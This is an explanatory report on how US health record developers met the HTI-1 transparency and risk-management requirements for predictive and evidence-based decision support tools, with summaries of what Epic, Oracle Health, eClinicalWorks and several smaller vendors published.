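# How US health record developers met the December 2024 transparency requirement for decision support

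## What the decision support criterion required by December 31, 2024

Hospitals and medical practices use electronic health record (EHR) software to keep patient records and place orders. Much of that software now also makes predictions. For example, it may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alert staff when the estimate is high. A nurse who sees the alert cannot tell from the estimate alone which patients' data was used to train the model or how often it is wrong.

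In December 2023 the US health department's office for health information technology (ONC) finalized a rule, HTI-1, that required developers of certified EHR software to supply a prescribed list of facts about each predictive tool and to manage the tool's risks. Companies such as Epic and Oracle Health had until December 31, 2024 to update their products. The requirements took effect and developers certified to them, but on October 26, 2026 ONC finalized a second rule, HTI-5, which removes both, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of HTI-5 by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives December 28, 2026 as the rule's general effective date, so the requirements will have lasted only about two years.

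### A voluntary program that covers most of the market

No federal law requires a company to certify its EHR software. The HITECH Act of 2009 required ONC to keep or recognize a voluntary certification program, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), the printed text of HTI-1. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, still calls the program voluntary. ONC writes the criteria, most of which describe something the software must be able to do, such as record a patient's demographics or send a summary of care to another hospital. Private certification bodies then certify products against those criteria. The certificate applies to a "Health IT Module", which can be a whole product or part of one.

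Developers could legally ignore HTI-1, but in practice those that want to sell to hospitals have little choice, because their customers need certified software. Hospitals rely on certification to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs, as Nonalgorithmic notes. Those programs use the Base EHR definition, ONC's list of the criteria that software must meet to count as a basic electronic health record. HTI-1 added the new decision support criterion to that list, and ONC has clarified that from 2025 a product not certified to that criterion does not meet the definition.

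The criterion therefore reaches nearly all hospitals. More than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals had adopted a certified EHR by 2024, according to *ONC*, a Healthcare Innovation article on the office's own data. Adoption was somewhat lower among office-based physicians. In a 2024 national survey reported in CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications*, 95.0% had an EHR and 83.6% used a certified one. Figures cited when the rule came out were slightly lower, at 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to the law firm Mintz's summary, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

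### Written rules and learned predictions

The requirement replaced an older one for "clinical decision support", which dated from 2012 and was codified at 45 CFR 170.315(a)(9). ONC had designed the older requirement with written rules in mind, such as a warning against one drug if the patient takes another. A certified product had to let users switch such interventions on and had to present them while the user was working in the software. Both requirements remain in the new criterion, 170.315(b)(11), which covers "decision support interventions" (DSIs), functions that inform a decision by the software's user. HIMSS, an industry association, notes in its fact sheet *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) that ONC dropped one older form of support, the linked reference look-ups known as InfoButtons.

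The new criterion mostly added requirements to the old one. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists nine differences between them. Users had to be able to switch on predictive tools as well as rule-based ones, even if the developer sold no predictive tools. They also had to be able to respond to rule-based alerts and export a record of the responses showing the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The other differences concern disclosure, safety-focused design and risk management, which is required only for predictive tools.

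The requirements for a tool depend on which of two definitions it meets. An evidence-based decision support intervention applies rules drawn from guidelines or research, and the software actively presents it to users during care. ONC's guide for clinicians, *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), gives the example of a rule that recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with a national task force's guidance. Besides pop-up alerts, order sets, icons and clinical calculators can count as actively presented if they appear in the clinician's workflow, but a background rule that allocates resources does not.

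A predictive DSI uses an algorithm or model that derives relationships from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The sepsis score is the standard example. Even a simple model can qualify if its relationships come from data. In its resource guide for developers, ONC (2024) lists LACE+, a fairly simple score for the risk of readmission, as a likely predictive DSI because its weights come from data. The SOFA index, which grades organ failure, likely isn't one, because a panel of experts decided its scoring. Body mass index likely isn't one either, because it is only weight divided by height squared. Growth charts are harder to classify. Their parameters come from a national sample of children, but the charts only describe how one variable is distributed and don't use it to make predictions.

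The definition has no limit by purpose or level of risk, so it covers many tools that few people would call clinical decision support. A large language model that drafts clinical notes likely counts, since the draft influences what the doctor documents. A model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments likely counts too. A model that routes patients' messages likely counts if it learned from who answered similar messages in the past, but routing by fixed rules does not. ONC excluded models that learn from unlabelled data, reasoning that developers could not feasibly describe them in the terms the rule requires. Language models are not exempt, because the next word in a text serves as the label and developers can check the output against it.

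Each developer decides whether its tool is a predictive DSI, using ONC's list of likely and unlikely examples as a guide. ONC does not apply these definitions to actual products, so the developer of a borderline tool decides for itself whether it must complete the required documentation.

### The items on the list

For each predictive tool, the software had to store 31 "source attributes", which people in the field usually call a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the official companion to the criterion, lists them in nine groups. The examples below describe an imaginary sepsis score. The last column shows how many items a developer could mark as unavailable.

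| Group | Items | What the developer describes | Example | May be unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the technical work; the value the tool produces; the type of output | A risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, which is a prediction | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients and users; whether the tool informs, augments or replaces clinical management | For nurses on adult wards; informs the decision to call a doctor | 0 |
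| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks and limitations | Not for children | 0 |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | Who was in and out of the training data; demographic and social inputs; how representative the data are; their relevance to the intended setting | Adult admissions to three city hospitals; age and sex are inputs | 0 |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it manages or reduces bias | The developer compared missed cases across racial groups | 0 |
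| External validation | 4 | The outside data or setting; who ran the test; how representative the outside data are; the process | A university tested the score on another hospital's records | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in data from the training source; the same two in outside data; studies of effects on patients | In held-back records the score caught 70 of 100 cases | 3 |
| Maintenance | 4 | How and how often the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for both in local data | The developer rechecks accuracy each quarter | 2 |
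| Update schedule | 2 | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance problems | Retraining once a year | 2 |

Developers could mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable (last column), including all the evidence on how a model performs outside the data that produced it. A hospital considering a sepsis score mostly wants to know whether it works on patients like its own. A developer could comply in full without answering that, as long as it reported how the model performed on test data from the original source and marked the rest as unavailable. But if the developer knew that outside validation had taken place, it had to add the results. ONC sensibly told clinicians to treat a gap as "a signal in itself" about the tool's quality, though this advice helps only those who open the card.

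ONC also allowed some gaps in the information about training data. Many hospitals use risk models from the published literature, such as the standard ten-year heart disease calculation, and a developer that builds one into its software may not have access to the original training data. The developer could then state that the information was unavailable and that nobody could recreate it. For a language model that takes only free text, the developer could state that the training data did not include variables such as race or language.

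The list for evidence-based tools is shorter and drier. Its 13 items begin with four facts about where the rule came from:

- the bibliographic citation for the research or guideline
- the developer who turned it into software
- the source of funding for that technical work
- the release date and any revision dates

The other nine items cover whether the rule uses particular data about the patient: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health (such as housing or income) and health status assessments. The developer had to disclose any of these that a rule used but did not have to list those it did not use. None of the 13 items covers how well the rule performs. ONC later stopped requiring certified products to support the data elements for sexual orientation and gender identity, citing Executive Order 14168.

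### What the certificate covers

A product's certificate covers the software's ability to hold, show and update the source attributes, and the developer attested to that ability itself. Nobody in government had checked the sepsis model inside a certified product. ONC wrote in its resource guide that the requirements are not meant to approve predictive tools or guarantee their quality.

The rule also set no required measure of validity or fairness, no baseline and no threshold, as Reed Smith's *ONC finalizes information sharing and algorithm transparency rule* notes. A model that misses half of all sepsis cases could be part of a certified product, provided its card reported the result. Because developers could choose their own measures, one might publish the share of true cases that its model catches and another the share of alerts that prove right, and a hospital could not compare the two.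 ONC deliberately left these choices open because it wanted users to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. It left professional bodies and industry to work out which measures suit which use, on the view that agreed standards could develop once the information was available. This approach is reasonable, but it depends on people reading the information and on standards having time to develop.

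Every certified product had to include blank fields for the card, even if its developer offered no predictive tools. The developer had to fill them in only for tools it supplied as part of the certified product, including another company's model if the developer had explicitly offered it to customers as part of the package. It did not have to fill them in for a model that a hospital built itself or bought separately, even if the model ran on data from the EHR and its output appeared on the clinician's screen. The hospital could complete the card for such a model but did not have to, so the same software could show two sepsis scores, only one of which had a completed card.

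The software had to show the cards, in plain language, to a "limited set of identified users" whom each hospital chose, but the cards did not have to be public. ONC prescribed no layout, and developers could keep their code and the details of model tuning private. Clinicians could publicly discuss anything they saw on a card. They did not have to look at the cards, but ONC's guide for clinicians urged them to ask their managers and developers to "show me the source attributes!"

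### From proposal to deadline

ONC proposed HTI-1 in April 2023. It released the final rule on December 13, 2023, and the Federal Register published it on January 9, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *ONC Steps into AI Regulation* (2024). The published version and some early summaries list February 8, 2024, as the effective date, but ONC postponed it in a separate notice. The rule took effect on March 11, 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page.

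Developers could certify to the new criterion from that day, which gave them less than ten months before the December 31 deadline. ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2025) explains that the Base EHR definition accepted either the old criterion or the new one for the rest of the year, so a product kept its standing while its developer worked on the update. HIMSS notes that ONC gave developers more time on other parts of HTI-1 so that they could concentrate on decision support in 2024. By the deadline, a developer with the old certificate had to update it and provide the new software to its customers, which ONC's *HTI-1 Key Dates* (2023) lists as separate steps.

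The old criterion expired on January 1, 2025. From that day, 45 CFR 170.402(b)(4) required developers to keep reviewing the source attributes and their risk management practices, and to update them as necessary, for as long as they held the certificate.

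## How a developer gained and kept certification

### Which tools were the developer's responsibility

A developer preparing for the deadline first had to decide which of its tools met the definition of a predictive DSI, and then which of those it supplied "as part of its Health IT Module". Only tools that met both conditions required the heaviest work.

ONC originally proposed that each developer attest "yes" or "no" to whether its product "enables or interfaces with" predictive tools. Only developers that answered "yes" would have had to meet the source attribute and risk management requirements to certify. In HTI-1, ONC (2024) explained that it dropped this attestation after developers objected that they often could not know what software their customers connected to the record. A truthful "no" could become wrong a few months later if a single hospital connected its own model. Cautious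 developers would have answered "yes" regardless, so nearly all developers would have given the same answer.

Some accounts of the final rule, including a summary by AHIMA, an association of health information professionals, still list a yes-or-no attestation among its requirements, but the regulation contains none. It required all certified products to have the same basic functions and gave developers further duties only for the tools they supplied. *Unveiling Progress*, an article from Drummond Group, a private certification body, describes the new wording as a recognition that hospitals will supply many predictive tools themselves.

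ONC reads "supplied" broadly, to mean that the developer has explicitly offered the tool. The term covers a published formula such as LACE+ once the developer builds it into the product, another company's language model that comes with the software, and any tool from the developer's own subsidiary. It does not cover an algorithm that an outside laboratory uses to produce a test result, even though the result goes into the record.

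As an illustration, suppose a hospital runs three models in the same certified EHR:

| Model | Who must fill in the source attributes | Who must manage its risks under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission model from the EHR developer | The developer | The developer |
| Sepsis model the hospital built itself | Nobody, though the hospital may | Nobody |
| Missed-appointment model the hospital bought from a third party | Nobody, though the hospital or the seller may | Nobody |

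For all three, the EHR developer has to provide the fields. If it later includes the missed-appointment model in its own package, it must also fill them in and manage the model's risks. ONC reasoned that such a developer would usually have a formal business relationship with the model's maker and could get the information. An app that the developer promotes in an online store is harder to classify, because the hospital chooses whether to install it but the developer has arguably offered it.

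A developer could get this sorting wrong or interpret the definitions in its own favour. ONC did not check individual tools, so the mistake would probably be noticed only if a hospital looked for a card and found empty fields.

### Building the functions

Every certified product had to let hospital-authorized users switch interventions on and configure them by role, so that a sepsis alert could go to ward nurses but not to pharmacists. For evidence-based DSIs, the product had to support rules that use certain core data, including diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results and vital signs. For predictive tools, it had to support the use of any item in the US Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), the federal standard list of patient data.

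Interventions also had to use information from other providers. If a referral summary lists a penicillin allergy and staff add it to the record, the software should be able to warn a doctor who then orders penicillin.

Clinicians could give feedback on rule-based alerts immediately or later. ONC's resource guide lets developers and their customers choose the possible responses, and no clinician had to respond. A hospital could use the exported feedback to find alerts that everyone dismisses. The rule required nothing similar for predictive tools, so a nurse who thought the sepsis score was often wrong had no guaranteed way to record that in the software.

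Authorized users also had to be able to read, fill in and change the source attributes, and to add their own for predictive tools. ONC had proposed requiring that users reach this information by direct display, drill-down or link, but it dropped that requirement after some commenters warned that it could clutter screens and discourage better designs. ONC also noted that a hospital could limit access to the staff who choose and install software. A nurse who receives an alert at such a hospital might be unable to see the source attributes.

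Developers had to involve users in designing these functions and test how well people could use them, a requirement known as safety-enhanced design. ONC let developers resubmit test results from the old criterion for unchanged functions, but expected new testing for additions such as editing the source attributes. Developers then published the results on the Certified Health IT Product List (CHPL), ONC's public database of certified products.

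Anyone who tries the export function should find it fairly easy to tell whether it works, because it either produces a file or doesn't. But a hospital with no interest in feedback data could run the software for years without trying the export, and so not notice that it was broken.

### Filling in the cards

The developer had to use plain language in the source attributes for the tools it supplied. ONC defined this as language the intended audience can readily understand and use, and encouraged developers to leave out technical detail that would be hard to follow. It set no minimum level of detail for the descriptions.

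The resource guide allows developers to leave the fields blank for the 11 items that could lawfully be unavailable, as long as the software shows that the information is missing.

Developers had to add only the later results they knew about. The resource guide describes a hospital that rechecks a model after three months of use without telling the developer. The hospital can then enter the new figures itself, so the same model can have different cards at different hospitals. The developer is not responsible for the accuracy of the hospital's figures.

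The most likely failure is that a card lists outside validation as unavailable when a published study exists. A reader cannot tell from the card whether nobody has tested the model or the developer hasn't looked for a study. Hospital data scientists and researchers who know the literature are most likely to notice the error, if the hospital gives them access to the card.

### Managing risks and publishing a summary

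The developer also had to carry out "intervention risk management" for each predictive tool it supplied. This had three parts, which the regulation describes in only a few lines:

- **Risk analysis.** The developer examines possible harms relating to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.
- **Risk mitigation.** It takes steps to reduce the risks it has identified.
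- **Governance.** It adopts policies and controls for the tool, including how it acquires, manages and uses data.

In the readmission example, the developer might find that the model's predictions are too low for patients whose earlier admissions were at other hospitals. This would be a validity problem, and possibly a fairness problem if those patients are mostly poor. The developer could add records from other hospitals or warn users about the gap. Its governance policy might name the person who decides whether to switch the model off.

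ONC pointed developers to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to several industry standards, but did not prescribe a method. Developers could apply more rigour to some tools than to others, which makes sense because a suicide-risk model deserves more scrutiny than one that predicts missed appointments. ONC's approach to other companies' models is less convincing. A developer that included one had to analyse its risks but did not have to review the maker's own risk management information.

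The developer had to post a summary of its risk management at a link that anyone could use "without any preconditions or additional steps", so it could not require a login or a sales form. The certification body had to review the summary before issuing a certificate and post it to the CHPL. Developers that supplied no predictive tools had nothing to summarize.

The developer chose how much detail to include and did not have to explain how it selected variables. Anyone can spot a dead link or a vague summary, but a vague summary is harder to act on because ONC set no minimum content. A developer could also publish a respectable summary of practices it rarely followed, and an outsider would be unlikely to discover this without a leak or a formal investigation.

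### Attesting, listing and delivering

With the software and documents ready, the developer applied to a certification body and attested that its product met the criterion. According to the resource guide, the body did not have to test the decision support functions, and there was no test tool or procedure for doing so. ONC's companion guide describes the body's task as verifying that the developer has attested.

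ONC had used the same method for the old criterion, and certification bodies could ask for supporting documents. But the method is a light check for a requirement with so many parts, and a developer could misread the rule and still be certified.

The body had somewhat more to examine in the related requirements. Besides the risk management summary, the application had to cover the usability testing, the developer's quality management system and its approach to accessibility. A developer could meet the accessibility requirement by stating that it had not used an accessibility-centred design standard. The product then appeared on the CHPL as certified to the DSI criterion. A later ONC rule, HTI-2, added privacy and security functions such as user authentication and audit logs, but gave developers until December 31, 2027 to certify to them.

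Customers still needed the new version by December 31, 2024. If a developer certified its product on time but was slow to deliver it, hospitals would have had a strong reason to complain, because they needed the update for Medicare's programs. They had less reason to check whether every field covered by the certification worked.

### Keeping the information current

Starting January 1, 2025, developers had to keep this information and the public summary of risk management current. ONC had proposed an annual review of the risk management documents but settled on updates "as necessary". It made updating an obligation of the developer, under the program's "Assurances" condition, rather than a feature of the product. ONC reasoned that models and their data change over time, so information that was accurate at certification could later mislead people.

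A developer that had certified without supplying any predictive tools had to meet the full requirements as soon as it added one. From January 1, 2026, version 3 of the USCDI data standard replaced version 1, so products had to enable decision support that used a wider set of patient data.

Outdated cards would have been hard to spot. The 13 items for evidence-based DSIs include release and revision dates, but the 31 items for predictive tools do not include the date of the last update. The card describes how often the developer intends to update the model, and the reader has to trust that the card matches the version in use. A hospital might suspect that a card was outdated if the scores shifted after a software upgrade and the card stayed the same.

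### Surveillance and penalties

Because products were tested so little before certification, enforcement depended on checks afterwards. Under 45 CFR 170.556, a certification body must investigate a product in use when it learns of facts that would make a reasonable person doubt that the product still conforms. Those facts often come from complaints, which a hospital can make to the developer, the certification body or ONC. In 2020, ONC made random inspections by certification bodies optional.

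If the body finds a non-conformity, the developer has 30 days to propose a corrective action plan. The plan must describe how widespread the problem is and how the developer will fix it for all affected customers, including those who never complained. The CHPL shows the non-conformity and the plan's progress. If the developer fails to submit an acceptable plan or to complete it, the body can suspend the certificate and eventually withdraw it.

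ONC can also intervene directly under 45 CFR 170.580, which is called direct review. It can do this when a product may pose a serious risk to public health or safety, when a certification body could not investigate effectively, or when a developer may have broken one of the program's ongoing conditions. ONC can require a corrective action plan, suspend a certificate or terminate it. After a termination, 45 CFR 170.581 bars the developer from getting any of its products certified until it satisfies ONC that it has fixed the problem for the affected customers.

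A ban would be disastrous for a company whose customers need certified software. It would also hurt hospitals, which cannot replace an EHR quickly, so ONC was unlikely to terminate a major product's certification over a poor description of training data. A corrective action plan was the realistic penalty for most failures under the DSI criterion.

Under 45 CFR 170.406, developers must also attest every six months that they comply with the program's conditions. These include the Assurances condition, which requires them to keep decision support information current. The attestation makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance, but it is another self-report by the developer.

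Surveillance could establish that a field was missing, a link was dead or a developer had ignored a known validation study. The rule set no standard for the fairness of a model or the quality of a risk analysis, so it was hard to establish that either was poor.

### Real world testing and the 2025 notices

Developers also had to test some certified functions in actual use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires them to test the interoperability of their products in the kind of setting where they sell them. Each year they submitted a testing plan to their certification body and later reported the results. This requirement had not covered the old decision support criterion, but it applied to the DSI criterion because ONC placed that criterion among the "care coordination" criteria in 45 CFR 170.315(b).

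HTI-1 notes that developers have "extensive flexibility" in designing these tests. They could test whether users were able to open the source attributes or export feedback, but did not have to test whether a sepsis model's predictions were correct.

ONC relaxed this requirement in ONC's *Real World Testing Condition and Maintenance of Certification Requirements Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025), dated June 30, 2025. Enforcement discretion means that the regulation remains in place but the agency announces that it will not enforce it. The notice made two changes:

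- **Plans for 2026.** ONC would not use direct review against a developer solely for failing to submit a plan, whichever criteria its product met.
- **Results from 2025.** ONC still expected reports, due by March 2026, for products certified to the criteria for application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software exchange data with the record. It would not pursue developers of other products for failing to report.

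ONC also promised not to penalize certification bodies for not reviewing the waived documents. The notice runs until December 31, 2026, or until the department revises the underlying rules, whichever comes first.

The notice therefore removed a possible check on the DSI criterion. Standard EHR products need API certification, so their developers still had to submit a report for 2025. But this exception applies to products rather than individual criteria, and the notice does not specify whether those reports had to cover decision support.

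The timing weakened the check further, because the 2025 reports covered products certified as of August 31, 2024, four months before the DSI deadline. A developer that added the DSI criterion that autumn would normally have planned its first real world test of it for 2026, but ONC waived the plans for that year. ONC later proposed to abolish the plans and limit the reports to API-focused criteria, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*.

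An earlier notice, dated April 29, 2025, covered the "Insights" condition, which requires developers to report statistics on how people use their products. According to ONC's fact sheet on the HTI-5 proposal, the notice reduced this reporting to one measure, the use of apps that connect through FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. The notice did not change the DSI criterion.

The cuts ONC made to the required patient data under Executive Order 14168 affected the DSI criterion, which refers to the same data standard. For the sex data element, ONC's clarifications now require a product to show only that it can use the codes for female and male. Neither the two notices nor this change suspended the requirements to complete the cards, manage the risks of predictive tools and keep both up to date.

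## What Epic, Oracle Health and other developers delivered

### The objections before the deadline

The EHR Association, the developers' trade group, objected to the deadline two months after ONC proposed HTI-1. In *The Undue Burden of ONC’s HTI-1 On Providers, HIT Developers*, its chair, David Bucciferro (2023), called the December 31, 2024 date "unrealistic" and argued that ONC was regulating the wrong companies. In the Association's view, an EHR mostly delivers alerts that someone else has written, so the Food and Drug Administration or the health department should put the duty on whoever creates them. The Association also expected duplicated work, since ten EHR companies that buy their drug warnings from the same publisher would all have to document the same warnings.

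The Association wanted ONC to limit the rule to interruptive alerts that the developer itself had created. It also pointed out that users take no action on a passive alert, so there is no action to record in the feedback.

ONC granted some of the Association's requests. It limited the documentation duty to tools that developers supplied and the feedback requirement to evidence-based DSIs, but did not limit the rule to interruptive alerts or to content developers had written themselves. It also delayed some requirements, including version 3 of the USCDI data standard, which it set for January 1, 2026, almost exactly what the Association had asked for.

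The Association still thought developers had too little time. Stephanie Jamison (2024) wrote *Concerns and Uncertainty In the Wake of Sweeping HTI-1 Rule* for the Association that April, with contributors from Altera Digital Health and Oracle Health. She acknowledged that ONC had narrowed the scope but asked for six to twelve months of enforcement discretion. ONC had not yet published a guide to the criterion, so developers were building the new functions from the text of the rule.

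Her best argument was that hospitals needed more time to upgrade. Most accept only one major upgrade a year, and developers often release new functions at least a year before customers have to use them. The Medicare agency, CMS, had previously allowed a "flex" year in which hospitals could use either the old or the new version, but it then tied the hospitals' date to the developers' date. A developer that shipped on December 31 would have left its customers no time to install the new version. ONC published its resource guide later in 2024 but kept the deadline.

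### Epic

Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025), the risk management summary that the rule required, is the most detailed public account of the company's work. It is dated March 26, 2025, almost three months after the deadline, but describes practices as of October 24, 2024. Epic may well have posted an earlier version, so the date is not evidence that the company missed the deadline.

Epic applies the same risk management process to predictive tools as to the rest of its software and adds scrutiny where a tool seems riskier. The factors it considers include:

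- how complex the tool is, and where people or software could fail
- whether its inputs include sensitive demographic data
- which decisions it informs, and who uses it
- whether it sits close to work with a high risk of unequal treatment
- whether Epic developed it or took it from outside research

For a tool from outside research, Epic reviews the validation the researchers have already done. For its own high-risk clinical models, it lists processes it "may use", including validation by clinical experts from its staff and its customers. Because of the word "may", a reader cannot tell which models went through which steps.

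Much of the remaining work falls to the hospital. Epic supplies software for testing a model on the hospital's own patients and comparing its performance across demographic groups. It also supplies tools to detect "feature drift", a change over time in the data that goes into a model. A hospital could run a sepsis score on last year's admissions, split the results by sex or race, and see whether the score misses more cases in one group. This is a reasonable division of labour, since a model that works in Wisconsin may not work in Texas. But it favours large hospitals with data scientists, and a small hospital may start using the score without testing it.

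Every three or six months, Epic itself evaluates the models it developed to decide which to improve and which to retire. It also collects customers' feedback and investigates possible risks. It publishes significant findings from these investigations to all organizations that use the tool involved. A hospital still choosing between sepsis scores would not receive findings about the scores it is considering.

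According to the summary, Epic sometimes develops and validates models inside a customer's own network to limit transfers of sensitive data. Epic prefers this method where feasible, but notes that some customers' patients are not diverse enough for a useful fairness analysis. The source attributes on such a model's card should therefore describe whose patients the developers used, and a hospital with a different population has good reason to read that description first.

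Epic mentions source attribute information, documentation inside the system and visual cues in the clinician's workflow as places where users find the cards, but it does not describe the menu or the screen. Epic also names no predictive tools and gives no performance figures in the summary, which the rule allowed. An outsider therefore cannot learn from the summary how many predictive tools Epic supplies or how well they work.

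### Oracle Health

Oracle Health sells two record systems. Oracle acquired the older one, Millennium, when it bought Cerner. It built the new one, Oracle Health EHR, independently of Cerner's platform, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health's new EHR now ready for adoption*.

The main evidence for Millennium is Oracle's disclosure of costs and limitations, *Cerner Corporation Certified Health IT Costs Information* (2024). It lists September 20, 2024, more than three months before the deadline, as the certification date for the 2024 version of the main clinical module. It does not specify whether the certificate covered the DSI criterion from that date, and developers can add criteria to a listing later.

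Millennium users can open the cards in a central "DSI Reference Library", but only after the hospital has configured access. The hospital must also give selected staff the right to add or change source attributes. Some attributes appear in a second application, for which the hospital must install special packages, and the feedback reports need a separate reporting application. A hospital that has not completed the setup could therefore be running certified software in which no clinician can open a card.

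Oracle supports outside predictive tools in Millennium only if they can work as apps that exchange data through FHIR. Hospitals also need to license the FHIR interfaces. A team that has built a sepsis model on its own server would presumably have to connect it this way before selecting it under the certified function.

Oracle's public risk summary covers more than the rule required. Oracle Health (2024) describes a review of all AI and machine learning in its healthcare products, which customer-facing tools must pass before release. The team that built a tool submits a standard set of documents, including a data assessment, a model evaluation, an operations plan and a "Health Model Card" for the people who will use it. Health and data science experts then review these documents. Oracle calls the reviewers impartial, but the process is internal and they assess only what the builders chose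 to submit.

The operations plan must cover monitoring of the model's inputs, performance, bias and "toxicity", which presumably means offensive or harmful text from a language model. Reviewers also consider case by case whether a human should check the output. Oracle's sequence is clearer than Epic's because it has a named set of documents and a fixed point at which a tool can fail. But like Epic, Oracle publishes no list of tools, no review results and no performance figures.

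Oracle (2025) reports that its new EHR received its certificate on October 3, 2025. The EHR's user guides are the best public source on how a clinician might come across a model card. According to Oracle's *View a Decision Support Intervention Summary*, when a notification has supporting information, the clinician selects "Open DSI Model Card" to open a dialog box. The information appears only "when available", so some notifications may have no card.

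Clinicians can also look up a card without waiting for a notification. They open a patient's chart, select "DSI References" under "Needs Attention" and search the library, according to Oracle's *Open the DSI Reference Library*. Staff with the right permissions can add a card for their own tool by choosing the predictive or evidence-based form, according to Oracle's *Create a New DSI Model Card*. This is a good design because the card is one step from the alert and a hospital can keep its home-built models in the same place as Oracle's.

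However, the library reached the new EHR only in an update after certification. Oracle's *DSI Reference Library 26.04.01* announces it as a new function, and the numbering suggests April 2026. An earlier version may have shown the cards in some other way, but users can get a convenient function months after the certification date.

### eClinicalWorks, MIE, DrChrono and Elation

eClinicalWorks, whose EHR is common in medical practices, finished its summary two weeks before the deadline. eClinicalWorks' *Summary of Intervention Risk Management Practices* (2024) is more specific about method than either Epic's or Oracle's. The company first classifies each predictive tool as clinical or non-clinical. A tool counts as clinical if it could affect a provider's decision, the patient's care or the patient's record, so a program that drafts visit notes would probably qualify.

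Licensed clinicians review the clinical tools under DCB-0129, an English standard for health software. They log each hazard, its causes and its controls, and rate the risk before and after those controls. Selected practices then pilot each tool on real patients. The company also tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model in the text it reads.

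Its approach to fairness is weaker. eClinicalWorks withholds demographic data from a tool unless the tool needs it, but this offers limited protection because other variables can stand in for race or income. It also tests for demographic parity "when necessary" by comparing the outputs for one group with those for the general population. A sepsis score that flags 20% of men and 20% of women would pass this test even if it caught 80 of every 100 true cases among men and only 50 among women. Comparing missed cases would reveal the problem, but the summary lists no such comparison.

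MIE's Ozwell platform connects its WebChart EHR to several AI models and can retrieve passages from guidelines that doctors have uploaded. In its undated *Intervention Risk Management for Predictive Decision Support Interventions with AI*, MIE writes that it "does not rely on representative datasets or automated systems" to ensure validity, fairness and freedom from bias. Instead, clinicians flag faults as they notice them, and MIE investigates the causes. Clinicians also have to replace outdated guidelines, because WebChart does not check them.

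MIE's candour is welcome, but its method cannot do what MIE uses it for. A doctor can spot a recommendation that is plainly wrong for one patient, but nobody can tell by looking at patients one at a time that a tool misses more cases in one group than in another. MIE's account is also inconsistent, since an earlier passage describes evaluating accuracy, sensitivity and specificity on relevant datasets. MIE publishes no results from any such evaluations and maintains that the rule does not require it to disclose specific risk metrics.

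DrChrono's decision support software is built around written rules. Its help page *Decision Support Intervention (DSI) Rules*, last modified on March 6, 2025, describes no predictive tool supplied by the company. Practices can use the built-in rules or write their own, and a flag appears in the patient's chart when the record meets all of a rule's conditions. A user who dismisses the flag can give a reason. The practice can then export a report that closely matches the regulation, listing the patient, rule, feedback, user, date, location and action taken.

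The source attributes on the help page match the regulation less closely. For custom rules, DrChrono lists seven kinds of patient data that the software can show as source attributes, including race and date of birth. The regulation lists nine, including social determinants of health and health status assessments, which the page omits. The form also has a field for who funded the research, whereas the regulation requires disclosure of who funded the technical work of turning it into software. The help page may be incomplete, but an attestation would not catch discrepancies like these.

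Elation Health gave the public more access than the other developers did. Its *Decision Support Interventions Regulatory Documentation* lists the source attributes for Note Assist, a tool that drafts visit notes from a transcript, on an open web page beside the risk summary. Elation built the tool on another company's language model and acknowledges that it does not control the training data. Users change or add source attributes through a feedback form, which looks like a rather limited version of the editing function the rule required.

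| Developer | Tools covered | Detail about practices | Performance figures | What is public | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | Predictive DSIs it supplies; none named | Moderate; many steps depend on risk | None | Risk summary | March 2025, for practices as of October 2024 |
| Oracle Health | All AI in its healthcare products; none named | Moderate; lists the required documents | None | Risk summary and user guides | 2024 |
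| eClinicalWorks | Predictive DSIs it supplies; none named | High; names standards, logs and tests | None | Risk summary | December 2024 |
| MIE | Ozwell | Long, but relies on clinicians' reports | None | Risk summary | Undated |
| DrChrono | Written rules | Instructions for users | None | Help page | March 2025 |
| Elation Health | Note Assist and quality reminders | Moderate; focuses on suppliers and bug reports | None in the risk summary | Risk summary and source attributes | Undated |

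Larger companies did not necessarily produce better documents. eClinicalWorks disclosed more about its tests than Epic did, and Elation, a much smaller company, published information that the larger ones made available only inside their software.

### Modules for sale

A small developer could buy these functions instead of building them. In July 2024, Darena Solutions began selling a "plug-and-play" module with fields for all the source attributes (Darena Solutions, 2024). That October, it announced that Drummond Group had certified its platform, MeldRx, to the DSI criterion, and described MeldRx as the first such module that other EHR companies could plug in (Darena Solutions, 2024). If that is correct, a developer that had built nothing by October could still buy the functions nearly three months before the deadline.

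A module removes part of the duplicated work the Association complained about, since one company can build the fields for many, but developers still have to write the descriptions. On Aidbox, a health data platform, app developers declare whether their app is a DSI and then fill in the source attributes themselves, according to Aidbox's *Source attributes*. The instructions copy most of the regulation's wording, but for the description of how well the training data represent different patients, they list only five of the nine variables, omitting race, ethnicity, language and sex. A developer who followed the shorter list without checking the cited regulation could produce a card with a serious gap.

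Sevocity, another EHR developer, lets clinic administrators edit the attributes under tabs such as "Purpose" and "Population". According to Sevocity's *Predictive DSI*, the tool is available only to customers with an active predictive integration.

### Certificates and known violations

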